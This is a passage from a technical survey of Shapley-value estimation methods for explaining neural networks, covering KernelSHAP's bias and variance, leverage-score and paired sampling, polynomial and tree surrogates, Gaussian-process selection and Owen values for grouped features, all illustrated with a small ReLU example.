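Bias is also severe when there are fewer coalitions than players. The constraint leaves the regression with d − 1 unknowns, so it needs at least d − 1 coalitions for a unique solution. If every coalition is paired with its complement, it needs twice as many, or 390 for 196 players, because both members of a pair constrain the same combination of players' values. With too few coalitions, software must either fail or pick one of infinitely many solutions.

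A common choice is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which pulls the estimates toward equal shares. If we evaluate one random coalition in the ReLU example and choose the solution this way, the estimates average 5/4, 3/4 and 0 over many runs, exactly halfway between the Shapley values and an equal split of 2/3 each. In a game that is a plain sum, k independent coalitions recover on average k/(d − 1) of each player's difference from the equal split. With 39 coalitions for 196 patches, the estimates would show on average a fifth of each difference, and averaging more such runs wouldn't correct this.

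In *SIM-Shapley*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the failure by adding an L2 penalty, a multiple of a sum of squares, and updating the estimates over many small batches of coalitions. The penalty guarantees a unique solution for every batch but pulls the values towards an equal split. They prove that the updates approach the method's own optimum. Their theory takes the KernelSHAP estimate as the ground truth, so their bounds don't cover the distance to the exact values.

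Unbiased KernelSHAP avoids these problems because it inverts the exact A and works even with one coalition. It is therefore safe to use when averaging over a very large number of short runs, but it is a poor choice for a single explanation.

### A convergence test and confidence intervals

Covert and Lee propose sampling until the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a small fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimated values, for example t = 0.01. This requires estimating the standard deviations during sampling.

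To estimate the uncertainty of unbiased KernelSHAP, one keeps a running estimate of the covariance of z v(z), converts it into a covariance for the Shapley values with a fixed matrix, and divides by m, the number of sampled coalitions. For the original version, Covert and Lee divide the sample into batches of k coalitions and solve a separate regression for each batch. The covariance of the batch estimates, multiplied by k/m, approximates the covariance of the full-sample estimate. The errors are roughly normal for large samples, so an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval.

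The same quantities can be used to predict how long the run will take. If the largest standard deviation is 5 per cent of the gap after 2,000 coalitions, reaching 1 per cent takes 5² = 25 times as many coalitions, or 50,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, these forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as the sample grew.

Batches work poorly at small budgets because each one must contain well over d − 1 coalitions. With 196 players, a budget of 2,440 coalitions allows perhaps six batches of about 400, and a standard deviation computed from six numbers is itself uncertain by about 30 per cent. Mayer and Wüthrich's variance formula is an alternative that can be estimated from the residuals of a single regression. In their four-player test game, it was already accurate with 256 draws.

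The test measures only the scatter between runs, so it would not detect an L1 penalty that removes the same feature every time. The threshold is also relative to the largest gap between players' values, so when the test passes at t = 0.01, the estimate for a player whose value is below about 2 per cent of that gap may still have the wrong sign.

In the ReLU example, the test at t = 0.01 would need about 620 draws for KernelSHAP and 8,400 for unbiased KernelSHAP. There are only six coalitions to draw from, and evaluating each once gives the exact answer.

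### Avoiding repeats and random weights

Drawing coalitions with replacement is wasteful when the budget is a sizeable fraction of 2^d, because many coalitions are drawn more than once. Storing each coalition's value avoids repeating the forward passes, but the original KernelSHAP still weights each distinct coalition by the number of times it was drawn, which is random.

For example, suppose seven draws in the ReLU game include {a, b} twice and every other coalition once. We then know the value of every coalition, but the weighted fit returns 1.875, 0.875 and −0.75 instead of the exact Shapley values of 1.833, 0.833 and −0.667.

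Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace each count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. If a coalition has probability p and there are L draws, its weight is proportional to

p / [1 − (1 − p)^L].

In the example, all six coalitions have the same p and therefore the same weight, so the fit is exact. For a coalition that comes up many times, the formula is close to p, the kernel weight. For a very rare coalition of any size, it is close to 1/L, because a rare coalition in the sample almost certainly came up exactly once. Using the plain kernel weights for the sampled coalitions performs badly because it gives too little weight to the rare ones, which have to represent the many rare coalitions that were not drawn.

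The SHAP library reduces repeats in another way, as Olsen and Jullum describe. It starts with coalitions of sizes 1 and d − 1. If the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once, the library includes them all with their exact kernel weights. It then applies the same test to sizes 2 and d − 2 with the remaining budget, and continues until the budget is too small for the next pair of sizes. It uses what is left to sample coalitions of the other sizes at random. For 196 players, the budget must reach about 2,280 coalitions to pass the test for sizes 1 and 195. The default budget of 2,440 therefore covers all 392 coalitions of those sizes and leaves 2,048 for sizes 2 to 194.

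Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 of the SHAP library adds the complement of every coalition it samples, except when the coalition contains exactly half the players. They could not tell whether this was deliberate. Their best variant adds the missing complements and uses the deterministic weights, and they report that it needs 5 to 50 per cent fewer evaluations than SHAP for the same accuracy.

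Repeats are mainly a problem for small games. With 196 players, hardly any of the 2,048 sampled coalitions will come up twice, so the counts are nearly all 1 and the new weights have almost no effect. With 20 players and a budget close to 2^20, most draws are repeats. Olsen and Jullum needed 81 million draws on average to collect every coalition by paired sampling, and 2.3 million with the SHAP library's approach.

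One can also sample without replacement from the start. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) does this using a distribution designed for unequal probabilities, and reports accuracy similar to that of the R package shapr. It also develops new ways to estimate the variance, since standard formulas assume independent draws.

### Leverage-score sampling

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression. Musco and Witter (2024) describe this choice as a heuristic in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. They replace it with leverage score sampling, a standard method for solving large regressions from a small sample of rows. A row's leverage score measures how much its fitted value changes when its own observed value changes. Rows with high scores contain information that the others lack,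 so they should be sampled more often.

Computing leverage scores normally requires going through the whole matrix, which here has 2^d − 2 rows. Musco and Witter prove that once the constraint is built into the regression, a coalition of size s has leverage score 1/C(d, s). The factor s(d − s) in the kernel cancels out because it has two opposite effects. Coalitions of size near d/2 get a smaller kernel weight, but their rows of ones and zeros are further from a row of equal entries, which increases their influence on the fit by the same factor.

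Every coalition size therefore has the same total leverage. Leverage SHAP picks a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1, then picks a random coalition of that size. The regression weights each sampled row by its kernel weight divided by its sampling probability, so the sampled problem matches the full one on average.

The table shows the share of draws at different sizes for 196 players. The middle row is a compromise between kernel and leverage sampling.

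| Sampling method | Sizes 1 and 195 | Sizes 1–10 and 186–195 | Sizes 66–130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel weights | 17% | 51% | 12% |
| Geometric mean of the two | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| Leverage scores | 1% | 10% | 33% |

The full algorithm also draws coalitions in complementary pairs and without replacement. It includes each pair independently with probability min(1, 2c/C(d, s)) and sets c so that the expected number of evaluations equals the budget. With a budget of 2,440 for 196 players, it evaluates about 12.5 coalitions of each size, whereas SHAP's default at the same budget evaluates all 196 coalitions of size 1.

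Musco and Witter's guarantee is as follows. For any ε > 0 and constant δ > 0, Leverage SHAP uses an expected

m = O( d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) )

evaluations and returns estimates φ̂ that satisfy efficiency. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of φ̂ over all coalitions, including those never evaluated, is at most 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley values, which is the smallest possible.

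This bounds how well the estimates fit the game, while users care about the distance to the Shapley values. Musco and Witter show that the first bound implies

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖².

Here γ is the weighted squared error of the best linear fit divided by the weighted sum of squares that the fit explains, after subtracting an equal split among the players. It measures how far the game is from a plain sum. In the ReLU example γ is 2/19. The four-coalition estimate 2, 1, −1 has a squared error of 1 over the six coalitions, compared with 2/3 for the Shapley values, so ε = 1/2 and the bound is 0.24. The actual error is 0.17.

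This guarantee has practical limits. The notation O(…) hides a constant factor, so users can't tell from the theorem how many coalitions to evaluate. Even with a constant of 1, setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for 196 players would require about 41,000 evaluations, nearly all of them because of the term d/(εδ). Users also don't know γ, which has no upper limit. If interactions dominate the game, the relative error can be large even when ε is small, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem of Arenas and colleagues that rules out fast relative approximation. Musco and Witter's released code also fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of letting it vary randomly. They believe the guarantee still holds for that version but have not proved it.

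### Guarantees for the KernelSHAP variants together

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, they knew of no comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP itself. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, supplied one, along with guarantees for unbiased KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, for sampling both with and without replacement. They require that ‖φ̂ − φ‖ < ε with probability above 1 − δ, so ε is now an absolute error. For the methods that solve a regression, it is enough to have

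m = O( G(residuals)/(δε²) + η log(d/δ) ),

and for unbiased KernelSHAP

m = O( G(values)/(δε²) ).

G is a sum of squares over all coalitions, with each square multiplied by the coalition's leverage score divided by its sampling probability, and η is the largest of these ratios. For the regression methods, the squared quantities are the weighted residuals of the linear fit. For unbiased KernelSHAP, they are the weighted coalition values, apart from an adjustment proportional to coalition size. This difference is why unbiased KernelSHAP was so much noisier in the ReLU example. Only the regression methods have the additional term η log(d/δ), which accounts for the coalitions needed to make the sampled matrix safe to invert. That term doesn't depend on ε, so it matters less as the required accuracy increases.

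The formula also shows when leverage scores are better than kernel weights. For 196 players, leverage sampling multiplies every squared residual by 195. Kernel sampling multiplies the squared residuals by about 12 for coalitions of size 1 and by about 574 for those of size 98. Kernel sampling is therefore better if the linear fit fails mainly for coalitions that keep or mask at most 18 players, and leverage sampling is better if it fails mainly for the sizes in between. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues show that kernel sampling needs at most about log d times as many coalitions as leverage sampling, and in favourable games fewer by a factor of up to d/log d. No sampling rule can be best for every network, because nobody knows in advance which coalitions have large residuals.

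Chen, Seshadri and colleagues propose the geometric mean of the two distributions as a compromise. Its bound is at most a constant factor worse than the bound for leverage sampling, and can be better by a factor of up to √d. *Adalina* (2026) derives the same distribution as the optimal one for a family of estimators that includes unbiased KernelSHAP. It also replaces the adjustment proportional to coalition size with a more general function of size. The modified estimator needs on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) evaluations, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Reducing δ from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent multiplies this expression by 1.8, whereas it would multiply one proportional to 1/δ by 10.

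## Why complementary pairs and richer surrogates reduce the error

KernelSHAP's error comes from its residuals, the part of the game that a linear function can't fit. Evaluating coalitions in complementary pairs cancels some of this error exactly. Replacing the linear function with a more flexible surrogate, such as a polynomial or a set of decision trees, leaves smaller residuals.

### Pairing as a heuristic

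Paired sampling evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other players. Covert and Lee proposed it for KernelSHAP as a simple way to reduce variance, but they could analyse it only for unbiased KernelSHAP, which averages terms of the form z v(z). They compared n pairs with 2n independent draws, so that both sides use the same number of evaluations. Pairing lowers the covariance matrix of the estimates by

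(1/2n) C G Cᵀ, where G = −Cov( z v(z), (**1** − z) v(**1** − z) )

and C is a fixed matrix that doesn't depend on the network. If G is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀGx is never negative for any vector x, pairing cannot increase the variance of any Shapley estimate.

Some games may violate this condition. A weaker condition, that the diagonal entries of G are never negative, holds for every game. Player i belongs to exactly one of z and its complement, so one of the two terms in its diagonal entry is always 0, and the entry reduces to the square of the average of zᵢ v(z). But each Shapley estimate also uses the off-diagonal entries of G, so the weaker condition doesn't guarantee an improvement.

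In the ReLU example, pairing reduces the mean squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP from 11.8/m to 6.7/m. Covert and Lee saw a similar reduction for the original KernelSHAP in their experiments, but had no comparable condition for it.

### Odd and even parts of a game

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supplied a general explanation. Write Sᶜ for the complement of S. Every value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

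v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2 and v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2.

Swapping a coalition for its complement flips the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The ReLU example splits as follows.

| Coalition | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| v_odd | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| v_even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

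Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. To prove this, take a coalition S of size s that contains player i. Its coefficient in the Shapley formula is (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d!. The complement has size d − s and leaves i out, so its coefficient is −(d − s)!(s − 1)!/d!, which is the same number with the opposite sign. We can therefore group the terms in pairs:

φᵢ = Σ [ (s − 1)!(d − s)!/d! ] × [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ], summed over the coalitions S that contain i.

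For an even function, v(S) and v(Sᶜ) are equal, so every term is 0. For player a in the example, the four differences are 2, 3, 0 and 2, with coefficients 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so their weighted sum is 11/6.

The split also explains the effect of reversing orders. Averaging a player's change over an order and its reverse gives exactly the change in v_odd along the original order. Apart from a constant, the parity game is purely odd with three players, so reversing the orders did not help, and purely even with four, so reversing them gave the exact answer.

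### What pairing does to the regression

Suppose we fit a function g to the sampled coalitions by weighted least squares. Let r(S) = v(S) − g(S) be its error at S, with odd and even parts r_odd and r_even. At the complement, the odd part of the error changes sign, so a pair contributes

r(S)² + r(Sᶜ)² = (r_even + r_odd)² + (r_even − r_odd)² = 2 r_even² + 2 r_odd².

The cross terms cancel. A coalition and its complement also have the same kernel weight, so the regression separates into two problems. One fits the odd part of g to the odd part of the game, and the other fits the even part of g to the even part of the game. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for any family of functions that contains the odd and even parts of each of its members, such as the linear functions or the polynomials up to a fixed order.

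For KernelSHAP, the even problem leaves nothing to estimate, because the even part of a linear function is a constant and the constraints fix it at [v(none) + v(all)]/2. The attributions therefore depend only on the odd part. Without pairing, a sample may include a coalition but not its complement, and the regression then adjusts the attributions to fit even effects that are unrelated to them. In the ReLU example, {c} alone gives φ_c = 0 and {a, b} alone gives φ_c = −1. These values differ only because of the even part, which averaging the pair removes.

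### Exact answers for interactions of order two

An interaction between players j and k contributes only when both are present, so it is a multiple of the product zⱼzₖ. The odd part of this product is

[ zⱼzₖ − (1 − zⱼ)(1 − zₖ) ] / 2 = (zⱼ + zₖ − 1)/2,

which is linear. A paired linear regression can therefore fit the odd part of any two-player interaction perfectly, and it gives each player half of the effect.

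Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that if no interaction involves more than two players, paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the regression has a unique solution. With d players, any d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough, so the coalitions don't have to be random.

The ReLU example has a three-way interaction of size 1. Without it, the full coalition would have the value 1 instead of 2, the Shapley values would be 3/2, 1/2 and −1, and any two complementary pairs would recover them. With the interaction, the estimates depend on which two pairs we evaluate.

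| Coalitions evaluated | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b, c}, {b}, {a, c} | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| {a}, {b, c}, {c}, {a, b} | 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {b}, {a, c}, {c}, {a, b} | 3/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Exact values | 11/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 |

Each of the three estimates has a squared error of 1/6.

If every valid choice of pairs gives the same answer, we can conclude only that the odd part of the game is linear. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using this agreement as a test that the interactions stop at order two, but that conclusion is too strong. In the four-player parity game, paired KernelSHAP returns zero for every player whichever pairs we choose, even though the game has an interaction of order four. If different choices of pairs give different answers, then some interaction must involve at least three players.

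A high-order interaction can also disturb the estimates for players who take no part in it. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-player game in which the first two players interact only with each other and the other three have a more complicated interaction. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws gave the first player −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815, because all players share the residuals in a regression. A single feature order and its reverse gave the first player −0.815, because the other three players' effects cancel out of each of its marginal contributions.

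### When pairing does not help

Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing is not guaranteed to beat independent sampling. With m evaluations, pairing gives only m/2 separate observations of the odd part, which increases the variance. It helps only if removing the noise from the even part reduces the variance by more.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for large samples, n pairs never have a higher variance than n single draws, but the pairs take twice as many evaluations. Their variance formulas imply that, at equal budgets, the variance with single draws is proportional to a weighted average of r_odd² + r_even², where r is now the residual of the best linear fit to the whole game. With pairs, it is proportional to the same weighted average of 2 r_odd². Pairing therefore reduces the variance if the weighted average of r_even² is larger than that of r_odd², and increases it, by at most a factor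 of two, if the average is smaller.

In the ReLU example, the squared residuals sum to 1/6 for the odd part and 1/2 for the even part. Pairing halves KernelSHAP's error for large m, from 0.67/m to 0.33/m. The three-player parity game has only odd residuals, so pairing doubles the error there.

Pairing can increase the error in small samples, especially when coalitions are drawn without replacement. Suppose we evaluate only four of the six coalitions in the ReLU example. Two random pairs give a mean squared error of 0.167, while four coalitions chosen at random, without regard to pairs, give 0.113. Two pairs provide direct information about only two of the players, so the third player's value must be inferred from the constraint. Of the 15 possible sets of four coalitions, 12 contain at least one coalition from each of the three pairs, and this better coverage reduces the error by more than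 the noise from the even part increases it.

### Polynomials: PolySHAP

Pairing does not change the odd residuals. To shrink them, we need a surrogate that fits the game better than a linear function but whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. More flexible surrogates also have more unknowns to determine from the same evaluations.

PolySHAP, described by Fumagalli and colleagues, extends KernelSHAP's regression by adding interactions. Its surrogate has a coefficient α_T for every set T of up to k players, and the predicted value of a coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets it contains. The kernel weights and constraints are the same as in KernelSHAP. After the fit, Harsanyi's rule divides each coefficient equally among the players in its set, so a player's Shapley value is the sum of α_T/|T| over the sets that contain the player.

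A surrogate that cannot represent the game may converge to the wrong Shapley values even with unlimited evaluations, an error called misspecification bias. PolySHAP avoids this error however badly its polynomial fits the game. Its weighted least squares fit projects the game onto a space of polynomials. Projecting that polynomial onto the smaller space of linear functions gives the same result as projecting the game there directly. The game and its best polynomial fit therefore have the same best linear fit, whose coefficients are the Shapley values of both. PolySHAP is consistent for every choice of interactions, provided that it keeps all the single-player terms.

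Richer surrogates make the regression larger. Solving it takes time proportional to m times the square of the number of terms. With 14 players, a polynomial of order three has 469 terms besides the constant. With 196 players, a polynomial of order two has 19,306 and one of order three has about 1.26 million. The regression needs roughly as many coalitions as terms to have a unique solution.

Under paired sampling, moving from order one to order two doesn't change the estimated Shapley values, because the added terms only improve the fit to the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the same happens at every odd order, so a paired fit of order three gives the same Shapley values as one of order four, provided the fits are unique. The first extension that can improve on paired KernelSHAP is therefore the third order, which has 1.2 million three-player terms for 196 patches.

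### Decision trees with a correction: RegressionMSR

Gradient-boosted trees can model high-order interactions without a separate term for each possible set of players. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to the evaluated coalitions, fits each later tree to the remaining errors, and adds up the trees' predictions. Each split in a tree depends on whether a particular player is in the coalition, so a path with five splits can represent an interaction of order five. Fitting takes time roughly proportional to the product of the numbers of trees, coalitions and players. The TreeSHAP algorithm then computes the exact Shapley values of the finished ensemble.

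Used alone, these values suffer from misspecification bias. Suppose each tree can ask only one question, so that the ensemble can add up individual effects but not represent interactions. If we fit it to all eight coalitions of the ReLU example with equal weights, it converges to

1/4 + (7/4)a + (3/4)b − (3/4)c.

Its Shapley values are 7/4, 3/4 and −3/4, each 1/12 below the exact value, even though every coalition has been evaluated. KernelSHAP's linear function is no more flexible, yet KernelSHAP is exact on the same data because it uses the kernel weights and the constraint, which ordinary tree fitting does not. Deeper trees would remove the bias here, but we can't count on the ensemble to represent the whole game for a large network.

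RegressionMSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco proposed in 2025, adds a correction. By additivity, if v̂ is the tree surrogate,

φ(v) = φ(v̂) + φ(v − v̂).

TreeSHAP computes the first term exactly. The second term is the Shapley values of the residuals. RegressionMSR estimates these values from the evaluated coalitions using maximum sample reuse (MSR). According to Fumagalli and colleagues, MSR is equivalent to unbiased KernelSHAP. In the ReLU example, applying the correction to all the coalitions adds back the missing 1/12 for each player.

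The noise of unbiased KernelSHAP is much less of a problem here because the values it averages are small residuals. The correction makes RegressionMSR consistent, so misspecification no longer affects the values it converges to, only how much noise remains at a given budget. Another risk at small budgets is that the correction will be too small. Trees usually fit their training coalitions better than other coalitions, so residuals computed on the training coalitions tend to understate the error.

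### A few odd interactions: OddSHAP

Fumagalli and colleagues designed OddSHAP to combine PolySHAP's consistency with the trees' ability to find important interactions. PolySHAP's interaction terms are neither odd nor even, so OddSHAP uses Fourier terms instead. The Fourier term for a set T of players is

χ_T(S) = +1 if S contains an even number of the players in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number.

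Swapping S for its complement changes the sign of χ_T if T has an odd number of players and leaves χ_T unchanged if T has an even number. Every Fourier term is therefore either odd or even, and the even ones can be dropped.

1. It samples complementary pairs without replacement, giving each coalition size the same total probability, as Leverage SHAP does.
2. It fits boosted trees to the sampled values and extracts the odd Fourier terms with the largest coefficients in the ensemble. By default, it has 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10. A procedure called ProxySPEX does the extraction.
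3. It discards the trees and fits a new weighted regression to v_odd, using all the single-player terms and the selected larger ones. With β_T for the fitted coefficients, the Shapley value of player i is −2 times the sum of β_T/|T| over the terms that contain i.

The odd part of the ReLU example has four Fourier terms, with coefficients of −7/8 for a, −3/8 for b, 3/8 for c and −1/8 for all three together. The Shapley value of player a is −2 × (−7/8 − 1/24) = 11/6.

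By default, OddSHAP's regression has one term for every ten coalitions in the budget. A budget of 2,440 coalitions for 196 players allows 244 terms, which leaves 48 for interactions after the 196 single-player terms. OddSHAP therefore relies on a small number of interactions accounting for most of the network's odd part, and on the trees finding those interactions.

If the trees select poor terms, the estimates become noisier but remain consistent, by the same projection argument as for PolySHAP. This argument does not apply to budgets below 10d (1,960 coalitions for 196 players), because OddSHAP then skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values uncorrected. Misspecification bias can therefore affect the result in full.

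Since the number of terms grows with the budget, the regression time grows with the cube of m. Going from 2,440 to 20,000 coalitions multiplies that time by about 550. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms at large budgets. They also note a possible drawback of ignoring the even part. Earlier work found that even and odd interactions are correlated in practice, so the even ones might help identify which odd ones matter.

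An alternative method from 2025, based on fractional factorial designs, evaluates a fixed set of coalitions whose number grows with d². It assumes that all interactions of order five or higher are zero, which introduces misspecification bias when they are not. The assumption is nearly true of the tree models that Fumagalli and colleagues examined, but their image and text networks had substantial interactions of those orders.

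### Choosing the next coalition: ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG

The methods described so far all fix their sampling rule in advance and treat the players alike, so a coalition's chance of selection depends only on its size. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli et al., 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on the earlier evaluations. It is intended for games in which each evaluation takes a lot of computation, for example because it requires retraining a model.

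Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown coalition values as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. Before any evaluations, the covariance between the values of two coalitions is

σ² × the product of βⱼ over the players j who belong to one of the two coalitions but not both.

Each βⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm estimates it from the data. Under the model, a βⱼ close to 1 means that the output probably changes little when player j enters or leaves. Evaluating some coalitions narrows the distributions of all the other coalitions' values. The Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so they have a joint normal distribution too. Its mean is the estimate, and its covariance measures the remaining uncertainty.

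At each step, ShaplEIG calculates how much evaluating each candidate coalition is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This expected information gain is −½ log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in the candidate's value that the Shapley values account for. The algorithm evaluates the candidate with the largest gain, re-estimates the βⱼ and repeats. The observed outputs affect the choice only through the βⱼ, so the method adapts by learning which players matter.

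If the Gaussian process assumes no noise, it reproduces the value of every evaluated coalition exactly, so the estimate is consistent and equals the exact Shapley values once we have evaluated all 2^d coalitions. Until then, the values it predicts for the missing coalitions depend on the assumed covariance, which can bias the estimate. In the ReLU example, for instance, if we had evaluated only the empty and full coalitions and set all the βⱼ equal, the estimate would give each feature 2/3. The stated uncertainty is also only as reliable as the assumed covariance.

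After t evaluations, a step of ShaplEIG with c candidates takes time on the order of t³ + ct² + d⁴. The t³ term comes from factorising the covariance matrix of the evaluated coalitions, and the d⁴ term from computing the prior covariance of the Shapley values. Computing that prior covariance directly involves all 2^d coalitions, and part of Rundel and colleagues' contribution was to reduce the time to the order of d⁴.

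*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Gaussian process splits into independent odd and even processes, and uses the odd one to reduce computation. If the evaluated coalitions come in pairs, the odd process gives the same distribution for the Shapley values as the full process with the same βⱼ, from half as many observations. Factorising the smaller matrix is up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG also selects coalitions in pairs, and the odd process gives the exact information gain for each pair.

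For example, a game might have three players, a, b and c, with βⱼ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and σ² = 1. When we have evaluated only the empty and full coalitions, the variance of the odd part is 0.42 for the pair {a}, {b, c}, 0.40 for {b}, {a, c} and 0.10 for {c}, {a, b}. With three players, the information gain ranks the pairs in the same order, so the rule selects {a} and {b, c} first. The pair {c}, {a, b} ranks last at this step because the values of {c} and the empty coalition are highly correlated under the model.

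ShapleyOG also saves computation by estimating the βⱼ again only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and updating the information gains incrementally in between. For 196 players, it starts from the 394 coalitions that keep or mask at most one player. Reaching 8,192 coalitions then takes 3,899 selection steps but only six estimates of the βⱼ. ShapleyOG computes the prior covariance of the Shapley values by numerical integration, using the integral behind the multilinear extension. The exact calculation still takes on the order of d⁴ operations, but a fixed number of integration points gives an approximation in on the order of d² operations. Even so, the time for each new estimate of the βⱼ grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so the method is better suited to networks that are slow to evaluate than to ones that can process thousands of coalitions a second.

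## Grouping features into superpixels and Owen hierarchies

We can shrink the problem before estimation starts by treating a group of features as one player. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but dividing it into an 8 by 8 grid leaves only 64 players, and VeriSHAP solved a game of that size exactly for a small network. Grouping changes the game, though. If we want the Shapley values of the original features, it introduces an error that evaluating more coalitions doesn't change.

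### Merging a group into one player

In the simplest grouping, which is flat, each group is kept or masked as a whole. For images, the groups can be square patches in a grid or superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels of similar colour found by a segmentation algorithm such as SLIC. For text, a group can be a word, a phrase or a sentence. A document of 400 tokens in 20 sentences has 2^400 coalitions of tokens but only about a million coalitions of sentences.

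In the ReLU example, merging b and c leaves two players, a and the group {b, c}. The group alone has value 0, and adding it to a leaves the value at 2, so the group's Shapley value is 0. But without merging, the Shapley values of b and c are 5/6 and −2/3, which sum to 1/6.

The difference comes from the three-way interaction, which has size 1. Harsanyi's rule splits an interaction equally among its members, so b and c together get 2/3 of it as two players but only 1/2 as one. The group's total from the other interactions is the same either way, because it gets all of the interactions inside the group and half of the one between a and c.

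The same reasoning applies to any grouping. If we add up the separate values of a group's features, the group's share of an interaction is the fraction of the interaction's features that are in the group. If we instead merge each group into a single feature, the share is one divided by the number of groups in the interaction. The two shares are equal for interactions of order one or two. Merging therefore changes a group's total only if the network has interactions of order three or more that are spread unevenly over the groups.

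*groupShapley* (2021) calls the sum of separate values "post-grouped Shapley" and shows that it matches the merged value only under certain conditions. *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) lists other ways to value a group besides merging, including a recent "Union Shapley value".

A group's value also doesn't show how the features inside it contribute. The group {b, c} has a value of 0 even though b raises the output and c lowers it. A heat map that divided the group's value equally between b and c would show attributions of 2, 0 and 0. Their squared error against the Shapley values is 7/6, seven times the error from masking one feature at a time.

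### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen proposed a less drastic grouping in *Values of games with a priori unions* (1977). Each player still gets its own value, but we average only over orders in which the members of each group enter one after another. Lecture notes from Leipzig University interpret the groups as blocs that each bargain as a unit over the total.

Suppose there are m groups, and player i belongs to a group of g players. The Owen value of i is

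φᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S [ |H|! (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) ].

Here H runs over sets of other groups, each kept whole, and |H| is the number of groups in H, not players. S runs over subsets of i's own group that exclude i. The formula applies the Shapley weights twice, once among the groups and once inside i's group.

With the groups {a} and {b, c}, four of the six orders remain. The orders b, a, c and c, a, b are excluded because a comes between b and c. Averaging the other four rows of the table of orders gives 2 for a, 3/4 for b and −3/4 for c. The values of b and c sum to 0, the same total that the group received as a single player. The Owen value always divides a group's credit among its members without changing the total.

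| Grouping | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley values) | 11/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 |
| {a} and {b, c} | 2 | 3/4 | −3/4 |
| {b} and {a, c} | 7/4 | 1 | −3/4 |
| {c} and {a, b} | 7/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 |

The Owen values for the three groupings average to the Shapley values. In *Applied cooperative game theory*, Wiese (2010) presents it as a general fact that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values over different partitions of the players.

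SHAP's documentation notes that Owen and Shapley values are the same for linear models. More generally, they are the same whenever no interaction involves more than two players, because any grouping splits a two-player interaction in half. In the ReLU example, they divide only the three-way interaction differently. With the groups {a} and {b, c}, the Owen values give 1/2 of it to a and 1/4 each to b and c, whereas the Shapley values give each player 1/3.

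The restriction on orders also reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. With 16 players in four groups of four, the formula needs only coalitions in which at most one group is partly present. Of these, 16 consist of whole groups. Another 448 have one partly present group, because there are 4 choices of that group, 14 ways to fill it partly and 8 combinations of the other groups. The total is 464, compared with 65,536 for the Shapley values.

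For larger games, this saving isn't enough. With 196 patches in 14 groups of 14, the Owen values need about 1.9 billion coalitions, which take three weeks to evaluate at 1,000 a second. One could instead sample random orders that keep each group together, with the same kind of sampling error as for ordinary random orders. One could also divide the groups further.

### Groups within groups

We can repeat the division until every group contains one player. In a binary hierarchy, each division splits a group into two halves. A player's value is then its average marginal contribution over all orders that keep the members of every group together at every level.

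Names for this value vary. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses "Owen values" for a single level of groups and "recursive Owen values", or Winter values, for nested groups. A contributor to the library argues on GitHub that its PartitionExplainer computes Winter values, although the documentation calls them Owen values.

To count the evaluations, consider a group at depth k of the tree, with the full set of players at depth 0. On the way down to this group, there were k splits, and at each one the other half can be entirely present or entirely absent. The group therefore has 2^k contexts, meaning combinations of surrounding players in which we must measure its effect. A balanced tree has 2^k groups at that depth, so there are 4^k pairs of a group and a context. Splitting a group in one context takes two evaluations, one with only the left half present and one with only the right half.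 For d players, where d is a power of two, adding up all the levels gives

2(d² − 1)/3 + 2,

in which the last 2 is for the empty and full coalitions. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive the same growth as a function of depth, on the order of 4 to the power of the depth.

| Players d | All coalitions | Two levels, √d groups of √d | Balanced binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
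| 16 | 65,536 | 464 | 172 |
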